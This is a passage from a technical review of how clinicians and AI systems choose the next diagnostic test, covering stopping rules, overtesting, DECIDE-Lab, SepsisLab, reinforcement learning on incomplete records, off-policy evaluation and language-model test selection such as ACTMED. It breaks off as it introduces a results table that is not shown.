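In the two-test example, such a rule leads to unnecessary testing. Suppose a system always proposes the most informative test and stops only when it is 95% sure whether the patient has the disease. It starts with B, and since neither result gives 95% certainty, every patient also has A. About 475 of the 1,000 patients test negative on both and end with a 1.9% probability of disease, which meets the target. The other 525 or so miss it, including those who test positive twice and end at 94.7%. The system would propose further tests for all of them, although they are all already above the 10% treatment threshold.

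A system that used the value of information would start with test A, recommend treatment for the 480 patients who test positive, and propose test B only for the other 520. The same patients would get treatment as under the confidence target, but with 1,520 tests instead of at least 2,000.

A confidence target can also end testing too early. For tuberculosis, the treatment threshold may be as low as a 2% probability of disease. If a system stops testing at a 96% probability that the patient is healthy, the remaining 4% probability of disease is still too high to justify withholding treatment.

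A fixed limit on the number of tests or on spending is easy to enforce, but it is the same for a patient whose treatment is already clear as for one whose treatment depends on the next result.

The third kind of rule stops testing when no remaining test could change the decision. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, measure how close a case is to that point by the probability that the decision would stay the same after further observations. For the patient at 30%, the decision to treat has a 48% chance of staying the same after test A and a 100% chance after test B.

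Their examples show that confidence is a poor guide to whether a decision will hold after further readings. In one pair with a decision threshold of 50%, a belief of 77.5% had only a 78% chance of staying above the threshold, while a belief of 59.9% was certain to stay above it because the remaining sensors were too weak to reverse it. But the measure is very hard to compute for large models, and it covers only how likely the decision is to change, not how much the patient would gain from the change.

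A complete rule must include both the gain from a test and its cost. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) work backwards from the last stage, when the clinician must act. At each earlier stage, they compare the expected loss from acting now with the cost of the next test plus the expected loss from continuing optimally after it. The clinician stops testing if acting now is no worse. Unlike one-step selection, this method accounts for later tests.

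*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, provides a quicker check: one should certainly stop when even perfect information would not be worth its cost. With a perfect test, the physician in the example would treat only the 300 sick patients, gaining an average of 2.7 units per patient instead of 2.0. Further testing that costs more than 0.7 units per patient therefore cannot be worthwhile, however accurate it is.

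All these calculations assume that the system interprets new results correctly. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, tested a system built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, on emergency visits for abdominal pain. The system was wrong in 28.3% of cases when it had only the patient's history, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after the full work-up. A developer therefore can't assume that more results will make a system more accurate, although Decision2Care did become more accurate after the work-up.

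Wu and Rus then added a program that estimated how likely the current diagnosis was to be wrong and decided whether to stop, continue or hand the case to a clinician. With this program, the system diagnosed 78.8% of the patients itself, with an error rate of 16.9% and an average of 0.68 tests. Under its original stopping rule, it had diagnosed all of them, with an error rate of 30.8% and an average of 1.53 tests. Handing over difficult cases explains some of the improvement, but a plain confidence cut-off that could also hand cases over had an error rate almost 9 percentage points higher than the new program. The result is exploratory because the researchers had already seen the correct diagnoses during development. When they divided the development data in 20 other ways, the program met its targets in only 6 of them.

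*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. A Qwen model given targeted rather than random extra information could become more or less ready to commit to a diagnosis without a matching improvement in accuracy. Planning that accounts for the cost of tests may help. *GraphDx* (2026) reports that its planner cut test costs by 20–54% while success rates rose from 50–68% to 79–93%. The system also used a structured map of medical knowledge, so accounting for cost may not fully explain the better diagnoses.

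### Unnecessary tests and what follows them

Physicians also test in search of certainty. Kassirer (1989), in *Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty*, linked discomfort with uncertainty to excessive testing. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, cite estimates that 20–50% of imaging is unnecessary. They say discomfort with uncertainty is perhaps the main cause, along with fear of lawsuits. In one study of trauma patients, physicians ordered 38% of CT scans mainly to protect themselves, and these scans changed care for only 2.2% of the patients who had them.

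*Do Laboratory Blood Tests Change Medical Care* cites an Australian hospital department where 28.6% of blood tests on admission and 69.3% of follow-up tests contributed nothing meaningful to the patient's management.

Such figures can overstate the waste because they classify tests by the results they happened to give. In the two-test example, 48% of patients have a positive A and receive the treatment they would have had without it. An auditor might count all those tests as useless, yet A was worth ordering because nobody knew the results beforehand. Physicians also fail to order tests that patients need. *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* cites rates of 20.6% for overuse of laboratory tests and 44.8% for underuse. A system that simply proposed fewer tests could therefore also do harm.

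The harm from an unnecessary test often comes later. Frequent blood draws can cause anaemia, according to *Guidelines for the prescription of standard hematology and biochemistry clinical laboratory tests*. Scans often turn up incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan. Waite and colleagues say these occur in 20–40% of CT and MRI examinations.

Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked 376 US internists what had happened after incidental findings. Of these, 77.2% had seen one lead to a new invasive test and 50.6% to a hospital stay. Harm to patients was reported by 86.7%, most often psychological, and physical harm by 15.6%. These percentages are of physicians who remembered at least one case, not of patients. Most physicians (90.9%) had also seen a follow-up uncover something important and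 treatable, but fruitless follow-ups were more common. About 31% of physicians saw fruitless ones at least monthly, compared with 15% who saw useful ones that often.

Cheap tests can also lead to further care. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* linked routine electrocardiograms and urine tests to more laboratory tests, scans and procedures in Medicare claims for healthy older people without symptoms.

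A system should therefore include the follow-up when it calculates the value of a test. If test A were a scan with incidental findings in 20% of patients, and following up each finding led to a net loss of 1 unit, the scan would lose 0.2 of its 0.22 units of value.

### DECIDE-Lab

*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) combines the value of information, treatment thresholds and rules for when to stop testing in one framework for laboratory tests. Allenbrand works for Quest Diagnostics, which sells such tests, and presents the framework as a new combination of established methods.

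DECIDE-Lab treats testing as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The patient is in one of several states, such as no sepsis, early sepsis or septic shock. The physician can't observe the state directly and knows only a probability for each one, which is updated after every test result. At each step the physician chooses to test, treat or keep observing. The patient's state may then change, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. For example, an infection can worsen while the physician waits for a result. Each action is scored for its benefits and drawbacks, and later benefits count for less. The solution to the model is the action with the highest expected total score for each possible set of probabilities. The physician should stop testing when the best treatment decision available now scores at least as high as the best test, counting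 whatever might follow that test.

In a simplified example, a patient has a 25% probability of sepsis and the treatment threshold is 50%. A negative result on a rapid test lowers the probability to 6.7%, and testing stops. A positive result raises it to 48.6%, and the physician orders a more specific test. A positive result on that second test raises the probability to 87.6%, which favours treatment, and a negative result lowers it to 20.8%, which favours observation. Neither rapid test result moves the probability above the threshold, so a one-step calculation would give that test a value of zero. It is useful only because it identifies the patients who need the second test.

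In a more realistic case, a 71-year-old has suspected pneumonia, signs of organ failure and a 30% probability of bacterial sepsis. The physician must decide whether to start antibiotics or keep observing. Correct treatment and correct observation each score 100, unnecessary antibiotics score 45, and missed sepsis scores 0, so the treatment threshold is a 35.5% probability of sepsis. Two blood tests are available. Testing procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, deducts 3 points, and testing lactate, a less specific marker of severe illness, deducts 1.5.

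| Strategy | Expected score after costs | Gain over no test |
|---|---|---|
| Observe without testing | 70.0 | 0 |
| Lactate only | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| Lactate, then procalcitonin | 80.5 | 10.5 |
| Procalcitonin only | 82.0 | 12.0 |

Procalcitonin changes the probability to either 61.1% or 11.1%. Lactate can't move it back across the threshold from either figure, so the physician should stop after procalcitonin. The physician also shouldn't start with lactate, even though it is cheaper, because procalcitonin would be worth ordering after either lactate result.

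This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed scores, which make unnecessary antibiotics more than half as bad as missed sepsis. If the penalty for unnecessary antibiotics were 10 points instead of 55, the treatment threshold would fall to 9%, and even a negative procalcitonin result would leave the patient's probability of sepsis above it. Neither test would then have any value, and the physician should start antibiotics at once. Allenbrand similarly points out that a heavier penalty for missed sepsis can favour immediate treatment over more testing.

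Allenbrand also outlines five areas of use:

- **Suspected heart attack:** Repeating the blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is worthwhile only if the first result leaves the patient at intermediate risk.
- **Sepsis:** Procalcitonin may add little to the decision to start antibiotics in a high-risk patient but may help later in deciding when to stop them.
- **Prostate cancer:** An MRI scan is most useful at intermediate risk, because a patient at high enough risk can go straight to biopsy.
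- **Autoimmune disease:** A positive screening test for antibodies should lead to more specific tests only if they could change referral or treatment.
- **Tuberculosis:** A rapid genetic test can be worthwhile because it allows earlier isolation, even if the patient still needs a slower culture.

Allenbrand calculated all the numerical results from assumed inputs. The accuracy figures for procalcitonin come from published studies, but the scores, the test costs and the accuracy of lactate are illustrative. The curves for suspected heart attack, which show that testing is most valuable at intermediate risk, are also illustrative. Allenbrand did not calibrate the framework on a group of patients or compare its advice with physicians' decisions, and proposes trying it next on a single, narrow use, such as repeat troponin testing.

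### Tests that change no treatment

Test B has zero value only if a test matters solely through its effect on treatment. *Misuse of Laboratory Tests and Diagnostic Procedures*, a 1982 article, criticizes excessive testing but also lists prognosis and reassurance among the purposes of tests. A patient who will get the same treatment either way may still want to know what is wrong and what to expect.

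Some patients feel less anxious after a test. *Patient-reported experiences and views on the Cytosponge test* followed 1,418 people who swallowed a small sponge that collects cells from the gullet. The share with clinically significant anxiety fell from 24% before the test to 12% afterwards, but there was no comparison group, and some participants had been nervous about the test itself. In *Same-Day Diagnosis Based on Histology for Women Suspected of Breast Cancer*, the average anxiety score fell from 44.4 to 28.2 by the next day among women with a benign result and stayed at 48.6 among women with cancer. These results also determined who needed cancer treatment, so the study does not show that reassurance alone would justify a test.

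Waite and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials in which testing did very little to reduce worry or symptoms in patients who were unlikely to have a serious illness. Testing may have prevented one later visit to the doctor for every 16 to 26 patients tested. TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* notes that the probability of serious disease in these trials was only about 0.5–3%, and that none took place in emergency departments or hospital wards. The findings may not apply to patients who are more likely to be seriously ill.

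A system can allow for these benefits by adding the value of knowing to a test's score. Suppose an explanation were worth 0.05 units to the patient with a 30% chance of disease, and the drawbacks of test B came to 0.02 units. B would then be worth doing even though it would not affect the treatment. The physician would have to be careful about what to tell a patient who tests negative, because out of every 1,000 such patients, 755 would test negative on B, and 90 of those 755 would have the disease.

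## How can a system learn to recommend tests from incomplete records?

To score a test, a system needs the frequency of each result among patients with each diagnosis. Pathfinder's developers got those figures from one expert. Most newer systems learn them from hospital records, which include results only for tests that someone ordered. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, the records don't show what the result would have been or whether it would have changed the diagnosis.

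Machine-learning researchers call this task active feature acquisition, or active sensing. For each case, the system chooses which missing measurements to obtain, weighing better predictions against the cost of measuring. Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* that most work on the task assumes complete training data. During training, a system can try out only the tests on record, even though it can propose any available test in a clinic.

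The harm done by missing test results depends on why they are missing. If a laboratory loses samples by accident, the results are "missing completely at random", and the remaining ones still represent all patients. If physicians order a lactate test whenever the recorded blood pressure is low, the results are "missing at random", which, despite the name, means that the recorded data explain the gaps. Developers can then correct for them. But physicians may also order lactate because a patient looks grey and clammy, which nobody writes down. The results are then "missing not at random", and patients with a lactate result differ from those without one in ways that aren't recorded.

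Systems learn to recommend tests in two main ways. Some estimate each missing result and calculate how much knowing it would affect the prediction. Others use reinforcement learning. The program works through many cases, gaining points for a correct diagnosis and losing points for each test, and gradually adopts the choices that score best. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) calls these approaches model-based and model-free, and also describes hybrids.

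### SepsisLab

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within hours, often before most laboratory results are available. *SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts every hour whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It also recommends the laboratory tests that would make the prediction more certain.

SepsisLab first estimates every missing result. A neural network reads the patient's earlier measurements and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each, for example a lactate of 3 units, give or take 2. The researchers train the network by hiding recorded results and comparing its estimates with them. It therefore learns about lactate only from patients who had it measured, and its estimates for other patients assume that they are similar.

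A second network turns the measured and estimated values into a risk of sepsis. The system then calculates how much the uncertainty about each missing value adds to the uncertainty about the risk. If the missing values vary independently, the formula is:

contribution of a test = (change in risk per unit of the result × standard deviation of the result)²

Suppose the risk rises by 5 percentage points per unit of lactate, and the estimate of lactate has a standard deviation of 2 units. Not knowing the lactate then makes the risk uncertain by about 10 points. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, suppose the risk rises by 8 points per unit and the standard deviation is 0.5 units, so not knowing it adds an uncertainty of about 4 points. The system recommends lactate first because it contributes more uncertainty. To combine the two, the system adds their squares, 100 and 16, and takes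 the square root. With both values missing, the risk is therefore uncertain by about 10.8 points, and measuring lactate would reduce this to 4. A test whose result is very hard to guess still ranks last if the risk barely depends on it. When missing results are correlated, the system adds a term for each pair to the sum of squares.

The formula is accurate only if the risk changes roughly in a straight line around the estimated values. Yin and colleagues therefore add a training step that searches for nearby values where the straight line fits worst and penalizes the network for the mismatch.

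*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes another version of SepsisLab, which six clinicians tried and liked. It recommends tests only when the entropy of the predicted risk exceeds a set threshold. To rank the tests, it draws 500 plausible results for each one, recalculates the uncertainty of the prediction each time, and picks the test with the lowest average uncertainty. This resembles expected information gain, but it measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions.

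The entropy threshold can miss useful tests. A predicted risk of 5% has low entropy, even if most of the patient's results are missing and a high lactate would raise the risk to 40%. The system might therefore never recommend a lactate test. Both versions also rank tests only by uncertainty, regardless of whether a result could change the treatment.

Yin and colleagues tested SepsisLab on past patients from two public intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and AmsterdamUMCdb, and from Ohio State University's medical center. The system started with only vital signs and could then request a small share of the laboratory results. Each score below is an area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

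| Laboratory results used | MIMIC-III | AmsterdamUMCdb | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, chosen at random | 0.761 | 0.772 | 0.785 |
| 2%, chosen by SepsisLab | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| 8%, chosen at random | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 8%, chosen by SepsisLab | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.929 |
| All recorded results | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.934 |

With 8% of the results, SepsisLab did almost as well as with all of them. Any sensible ranking would have given most of its advantage over random choice. The best competing method scored 0.822, 0.823 and 0.916 with the same 8%, so SepsisLab's refinements added less than 0.02.

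The companion study by Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on MIMIC-III. The AUC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results the system requested, and 0.90 with all of them. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the AUC was 0.72 with no laboratory results, 0.78 with the requested results, and 0.79 with all of them. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, since their AUCs differ even with all results from the same database (0.837 in one and 0.90 in the other).

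A more serious problem with the results in the table is that the system often recommended a test that nobody had done at that point. Yin and colleagues then treated an estimate based on the patient's other measurements as the result. This must have happened often with some tests, such as lactate, which was missing from 88–90% of the sets of measurements in the three databases. Such an estimate can't replace a blood test, because it contains only what the other measurements already show. If those measurements included laboratory results that the system hadn't recommended obtaining, the estimate also gave it some of their information. The table therefore doesn't show how accurate SepsisLab would be if clinicians carried out the tests it recommended.

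### Learning a policy by trial and error

SepsisLab chooses one test at a time by a formula, whereas a program trained by reinforcement learning can in principle learn sequences of tests that work well together. *Effective Medical Test Suggestions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early program of this type. It asks about symptoms, may then propose a set of tests from a list of 36, and names a disease. With 200 possible diseases, it proposed tests for about 48% of patients, an average of 4.77 tests each. Its first choice of disease was correct in 64.74% of cases, compared with 54.69% for an earlier program that used symptoms alone. The correct disease was among its top five choices in 89.75% of cases, compared with 80.88% for the earlier program.

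The points in such a scheme determine what the program learns. This program gained 0.87 points for a correct diagnosis, lost 0.71 for a wrong one and lost 0.0084 for each test. It also gained 0.19 points for each symptom or abnormal result it uncovered. With this bonus, any test with more than about a 4% chance of an abnormal result raised the program's expected score, whether or not it helped with the diagnosis. Five such findings earned more points than a correct diagnosis. The researchers added the bonus to speed up the search for useful findings, but in a clinic it would encourage the over-testing that such systems should prevent.

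All the patients were simulated. The researchers used a hospital's tables of how often each disease produces each finding to generate a million patients for training, and made every disease equally common. Every patient had a result for every test, so the experiment avoided the problem of incomplete records.

In *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL*, Chang, Mai and Goldenberg (2019) trained a program on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III to decide which measurements to take at each point in a patient's stay. The program gains points when a measurement moves the predicted risk of death towards what happened, and loses points for each measurement. They estimate that it could either take 31% fewer measurements than physicians did or improve predictions three times as much.

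MedRIA, a more recent program, learned from about 900,000 outpatient consultations at 76 hospitals in Shenzhen, China. *AI-Driven Diagnostic Assistance in Medical Inquiry* (Zou, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.955 for emergency patients and 0.943 for pediatric patients. Most of these patients were children with nose and throat infections, so the scores are little evidence of how well the program would handle harder diagnoses.

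Zou and colleagues dealt with missing results in the way they awarded points. A question or test counts towards the diagnosis only if the physician also checked that item, and MedRIA gets a bonus for each match. If physicians regularly overlooked a useful test, MedRIA would earn no points for recommending it. The points for each step also depend on how far a finding moves the prediction in either direction, so a finding that points away from the physician's final diagnosis can earn as much as one that points towards it.

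Since then, researchers have put more effort into comparing methods fairly. *AFABench* (2025) introduced the first common benchmark for active feature acquisition, covering one-step methods, reinforcement learning and other ways of planning ahead. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) uses the same fixed diagnostic model with every method of choosing evidence, so a better score can't come from a better diagnostic model. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning typically needs a very large number of cases, while only a few hundred are available for many clinical problems. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) proposes an alternative to both reinforcement learning and information gain that gives more weight to distinguishing between the most likely diagnoses.

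### Planning ahead with missing results

Reinforcement learning should be most useful when tests are informative only in combination, like the morning and evening hormone readings in the earlier example. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray that is informative only after an electrocardiogram. But incomplete records are also most harmful in these cases, because a program needs data from patients who had both tests to learn that the tests are informative together.

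Rezvan and colleagues prove that when results are missing completely at random, the gaps don't change the calculated value of a single next test, but they can lower the value of a plan that needs several tests.

Their main example can be restated in medical terms. Suppose a genetic test shows which of two blood markers to measure, and that marker then settles the diagnosis. A scan costs as much as the two tests together and is right 75% of the time. The best plan is to do the genetic test and then measure the marker. Now suppose the relevant marker is missing from 60% of the records. In those cases, a program that starts with the genetic test has to guess and is right half the time. The plan therefore appears to be right in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of cases, so the program learns to recommend the scan. More records with the same gaps would not correct the mistake.

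The system could learn only from complete records, but there may be hardly any. If each of twenty tests is missing from 30% of records, independently of the others, only about 8 records in 10,000 are complete. The system could instead fill in the gaps with values drawn from a statistical model of the data. To learn about a plan of three tests, the model needs records that contain all three, and 34% do.

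Rezvan and colleagues compared six methods on eight datasets, including data on HIV, diabetes and heart disease. They trained each method on complete data and again after removing 70% of the values at random. The scores below are averages over the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Type | Complete data | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACO | Plans ahead without reinforcement learning | 0.758 | 0.696 |
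| GDFS | One-step | 0.745 | 0.686 |
| OL | Reinforcement learning | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| JAFA | Reinforcement learning | 0.707 | 0.635 |
| DIME | One-step | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| ODIN | Reinforcement learning | 0.667 | 0.658 |

DIME, a one-step method, ranked fifth of the six methods with complete data but first, by a small margin, with incomplete data. Even with complete data, none of the three reinforcement-learning methods beat the better one-step method. GDFS is also a one-step method, but it lost accuracy with incomplete data because it learns from sequences of its own choices. When 70% of values are missing, only 2.7% of records contain all the results of a given three-test sequence.

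Filling in the missing values recovered part of the loss for several methods, but in some cases it made them worse. Rezvan and colleagues suggest that the task can become easier when unhelpful measurements are missing. The losses might be larger in hospitals than in this experiment, because the model that made the final predictions had learned from complete data and because the researchers removed values at random in the main comparison, whereas physicians leave out tests for reasons.

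### Why scores on old records mislead

Physicians choose whom to test, so having had a test is itself evidence of disease. Suppose physicians order test A for the 200 of 1,000 patients who worry them most. Half of those 200 have the disease, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model trained on these records would estimate a 50% chance of disease for anyone who had test A, before considering the result, and 75% after a positive result. These estimates are correct for the patients in the records, so the model would look well calibrated. If a system then ordered test A for everyone, only 14% of the people tested would have the disease, and the correct estimate after a positive result would be 33%. The model of Chang and colleagues could make this mistake because it uses both the value of each measurement and a marker of whether the measurement was taken.

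Developers also have to decide what to do when a system proposes a test that nobody carried out. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) criticize two common solutions in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*. One is to fill in the average result expected for that patient, which removes the distinction between high and low values that a real test would reveal. The other is to block the request and make the system choose something else, so the evaluation measures a different policy from the one that clinicians would use. The difference is greatest for tests that physicians seldom ordered. In experiments on simulated data, they found that such shortcuts can lead to badly wrong conclusions about how well a system performs.

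The diagnosis in the record may also depend on which tests were ordered. Zou and colleagues judged MedRIA against the physician's final diagnosis. If the physician missed a disease because nobody ordered the right test, a system that proposed the test and found the disease would be marked wrong.

A score from one hospital may not apply to another, because ordering habits differ. In the SepsisLab data, urine output was missing from 23% of the Amsterdam measurements and 39% of those from Ohio State. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, the figures were 29% and 50%. Chang and colleagues warn that the timing of measurements also varies between doctors and between hospitals, which can make a prediction model less accurate at a new hospital. Ordering habits can also differ between groups of patients. If physicians order a test less often for women than for men with the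 same symptoms, the records contain less evidence about the women, and a system that imitates physicians will recommend the test less often for women too.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new way of choosing tests would perform, using records of patients whose tests were chosen another way. The best-known method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who had a test that similar patients rarely had.

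Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, and physicians gave 160 of them a certain test. They tested only 80 of the 800 patients with normal blood pressure. When a system has the test result, it misdiagnoses 20% of patients with low blood pressure and 5% of the others. It therefore makes 36 errors among the 240 tested patients, a rate of 15%. But each tested patient with low blood pressure represents 1.25 patients, and each one with normal blood pressure represents 10. With these weights, the errors come to 80 per 1,000, so the error rate would be 8% if physicians tested everyone.

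The weighted estimate is less precise than it looks. Only 4 errors occurred among the 80 patients with normal blood pressure, and two more in that group would raise the estimate from 8% to 10%.

The correction also depends on assumptions, which von Kleist and colleagues set out:

- The recorded data must explain the physicians' choices. If physicians tested the patients with normal blood pressure who looked ill, and nobody recorded how they looked, the weights would be wrong.
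- Every test that the system might propose must have some chance of having been done in similar patients. No weight can make up for a group that nobody tested.
- For some methods, the test itself must not affect the patient's condition. Most blood tests meet this condition, but an invasive examination of the heart's arteries can cause bleeding or infection.

If unrecorded reasons influenced the choice of tests and the tests also affected patients, evaluators can't determine from the records how the new policy would perform. If neither is the case, they can use the data much more efficiently. They can use a patient who had five tests to evaluate any policy that chooses only from those five, because they can hide the results the policy didn't request. Ordinary off-policy methods need patients whose physicians made the same choices as the new policy. Von Kleist and colleagues cite a related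 study in which using this property made data use 50 times as efficient.

Chang and colleagues had too few exact matches to use weighting, so they trained a model to predict how much each set of measurements would improve the forecast, and applied it to the sets their program chose. Their figure of 31% fewer measurements therefore depends on that model's predictions for combinations that physicians may rarely or never have used.

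Developers can't tell from the records alone whether unrecorded reasons affected which results are missing. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) presents methods that work when results are missing at random, and says other cases need additional techniques. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) presents such a technique, but it requires an assumption about why the data are missing, and the paper lists the difficulty of justifying that assumption as a limitation.

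A test can also look less useful than it is because few patients had it. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, give the example of spinal-fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease, which physicians order mainly for patients at high risk. Suppose only three patients in the records had an abnormal result, and all three had the disease. A model that starts by treating every disease frequency as equally likely would give the next such patient an 80% probability of disease, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. With 300 such patients, all with the disease, the figures would be 99.7% and 0.03 bits. Much of the apparent uncertainty after the test therefore comes from the shortage of records.

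Kobayashi and colleagues correct for this by averaging the entropy over all frequencies compatible with the data. They report that this consistently reduced the error in estimates of a policy's value on both simulated and real data. In the example with three patients, the correction lowers the entropy from 0.72 to 0.60 bits, but the test still looks far less informative than it would with 300 patients.

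In some cases, existing records can't show how informative a different choice of tests would be, however many patients they include. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, considers a quantity that varies over four points in time. The records contain its value at the first point and its average over all four. Zhang constructs two patterns of correlation over time that fit such records equally well. Under one, measuring at the second and third points instead would explain 68% of the variation in the average, and under the other it would explain 83%. Zhang also shows that a few well-chosen extra measurements can determine how much the alternative would explain without revealing the whole pattern. A hospital could likewise carry out a rarely used test on a sample of patients before deciding how often a system should recommend it.

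### Records that reflect the advice

Von Kleist and colleagues point out that when clinicians follow a system's advice on which tests to order, the pattern of missing data in later records changes. A model trained on the old pattern may then become less accurate, and retraining it on the new records can create further problems.

Suppose a system undervalues the spinal-fluid test because few patients had it. It recommends the test less often than physicians used to order it, so the new records contain even fewer results. After retraining on those records, the system rates the test even lower. The opposite would happen to a test the system recommends often, because the new records would contain more of its results. MedRIA's bonus for matching physicians would make the problem worse. If physicians followed its advice and the developers retrained it on their records, the bonus would reward MedRIA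 for repeating its own earlier recommendations. These effects follow from how the systems learn, but the studies of SepsisLab and MedRIA did not track either system through such a cycle.

Later evaluation would also be harder if clinicians followed the advice too consistently. If the system never proposed a test for a certain kind of patient and clinicians always agreed, the records would contain no results of that test for such patients. Off-policy evaluation could then not show whether the system was wrong to leave the test out.

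A hospital can reduce these problems by recording what the system proposed, what the clinician ordered and why the two differed. Developers could then separate the tests that clinicians chose themselves from those they ordered on the system's advice. When two tests score almost equally, the system could also choose between them at random with known probabilities. Patients would lose little, and evaluators would know the correct weights instead of estimating them from physicians' past behaviour.

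## How do language models choose the next test?

SepsisLab and MedRIA had to learn about each test from patient records. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including medical text, so developers can ask one about a rarely ordered test without first collecting records of patients who had it.

Developers use language models to choose tests in three ways. The simplest is to describe the patient and ask the model which test to do next. Another is to ask the model only for probabilities and plausible results, and let a formula pick the test. The third is to train the model by reinforcement learning on simulated patients, so that it learns from the outcomes of its own choices.

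### Asking the model directly

Asking a model directly what to do next can be an easy or a hard task, depending on how much the model has to come up with. In the experiments on ACTMED, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave a model the findings so far and a list of the remaining tests, and asked it to name the most informative one. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), the model gets no list and has to make one request of its own, such as a scan or a question about medication, without seeing which findings exist. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), the findings arrive one at a time, and the model only decides whether to wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses.

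Models often make mistakes when their test requests are open-ended. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang et al., 2026) examined 222 cases worked through by the medical model MedGemma and found errors in 155. The model often ordered tests that had no clear connection to the diagnoses it had listed. It also kept a diagnosis despite contrary results, or switched between unrelated ones. In longer cases, it lost track of which tests it had already ordered.

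Models may also stop too early. In tests reported in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 made a diagnosis after about 2.5 turns on average. Two systems in which several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed the case stopped even sooner and were hardly more accurate.

Even when a model chooses from a list, its choices may depend little on the individual patient. Before showing GPT-4o any patients, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked it for the three most useful measurements for diagnosing diabetes, and it listed glucose, body mass index and insulin. When it then chose step by step for one patient at a time, it almost always picked the same three. Measurements that are best on average may well be best for many individuals, but choosing step by step was barely more accurate than using a fixed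 list (55.0% against 54.8%).

### ACTMED

ACTMED uses the language model for estimates and makes the choice with a formula. It considers one disease at a time and proceeds as follows:

1. The model reads a short description of the patient and returns a probability of the disease.
2. For each available test, the model makes up ten plausible results for this patient.
3. The program adds each made-up result to the description in turn, and the model returns a new probability.
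4. The program calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each new probability from the original one and averages the ten values.
5. The program divides each test's average by a cost term and proposes the test with the highest score.

Once the clinician enters a real result, the program discards the made-up ones and starts again. In the experiments, every test had the same cost, because realistic costs would have required expert input. Scoring one test took about 20 seconds, so ten tests would take over three minutes unless the program scored them in parallel.

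In one example, ACTMED had to judge whether a patient had hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver, and could choose from ten blood tests. AST, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, scored highest at 0.316, followed by bilirubin at 0.191 and ALT, a similar enzyme, at 0.172. After the AST result, every remaining test scored below 0.03, with ALT at 0.014. The overlap between AST and ALT may explain part of ALT's drop, but the score for cholesterol also fell, from 0.124 to 0.020.

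ACTMED stops when no remaining test scores high enough. The minimum score depends on how far the current probability is from 50%, the point at which ACTMED switches between "healthy" and "sick". The developers choose what share of that distance a test should be expected to cover. If they choose one half, the target for a patient at 30% is 40%. The divergence for a move from 30% to 40% is 0.033 bits, so a test must score at least that much. Tests A and B from the running example score 0.24 and 0.34 bits, so both would qualify.

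For a patient at 5%, the target is 27.5% and the minimum rises to 0.39 bits. Test B would score only 0.09 bits, so ACTMED would stop. But with the 10% treatment threshold used earlier, test B is worth 0.27 units to this patient, because a positive result would lead the physician to treat. Developers could replace the 50% with the treatment threshold, which would lower the minimum to 0.008 bits and allow test B. However, the rule would then also allow test B for the patient at 30%, even though the result can't change that patient's treatment.

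### How well ACTMED chose

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED on data from 157 patients assessed for kidney disease, 112 people with and without hepatitis C, and 768 women assessed for diabetes. They also used about 110 simulated cases of various diseases, each paired with an artificial counterpart whose laboratory results pointed away from the diagnosis. ACTMED could order three tests per patient. For comparison, the same language model made diagnoses from three tests chosen in other ways, or from all the results. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o, leaving out kidney disease, where even choosing tests at random gave 99.5% accuracy.

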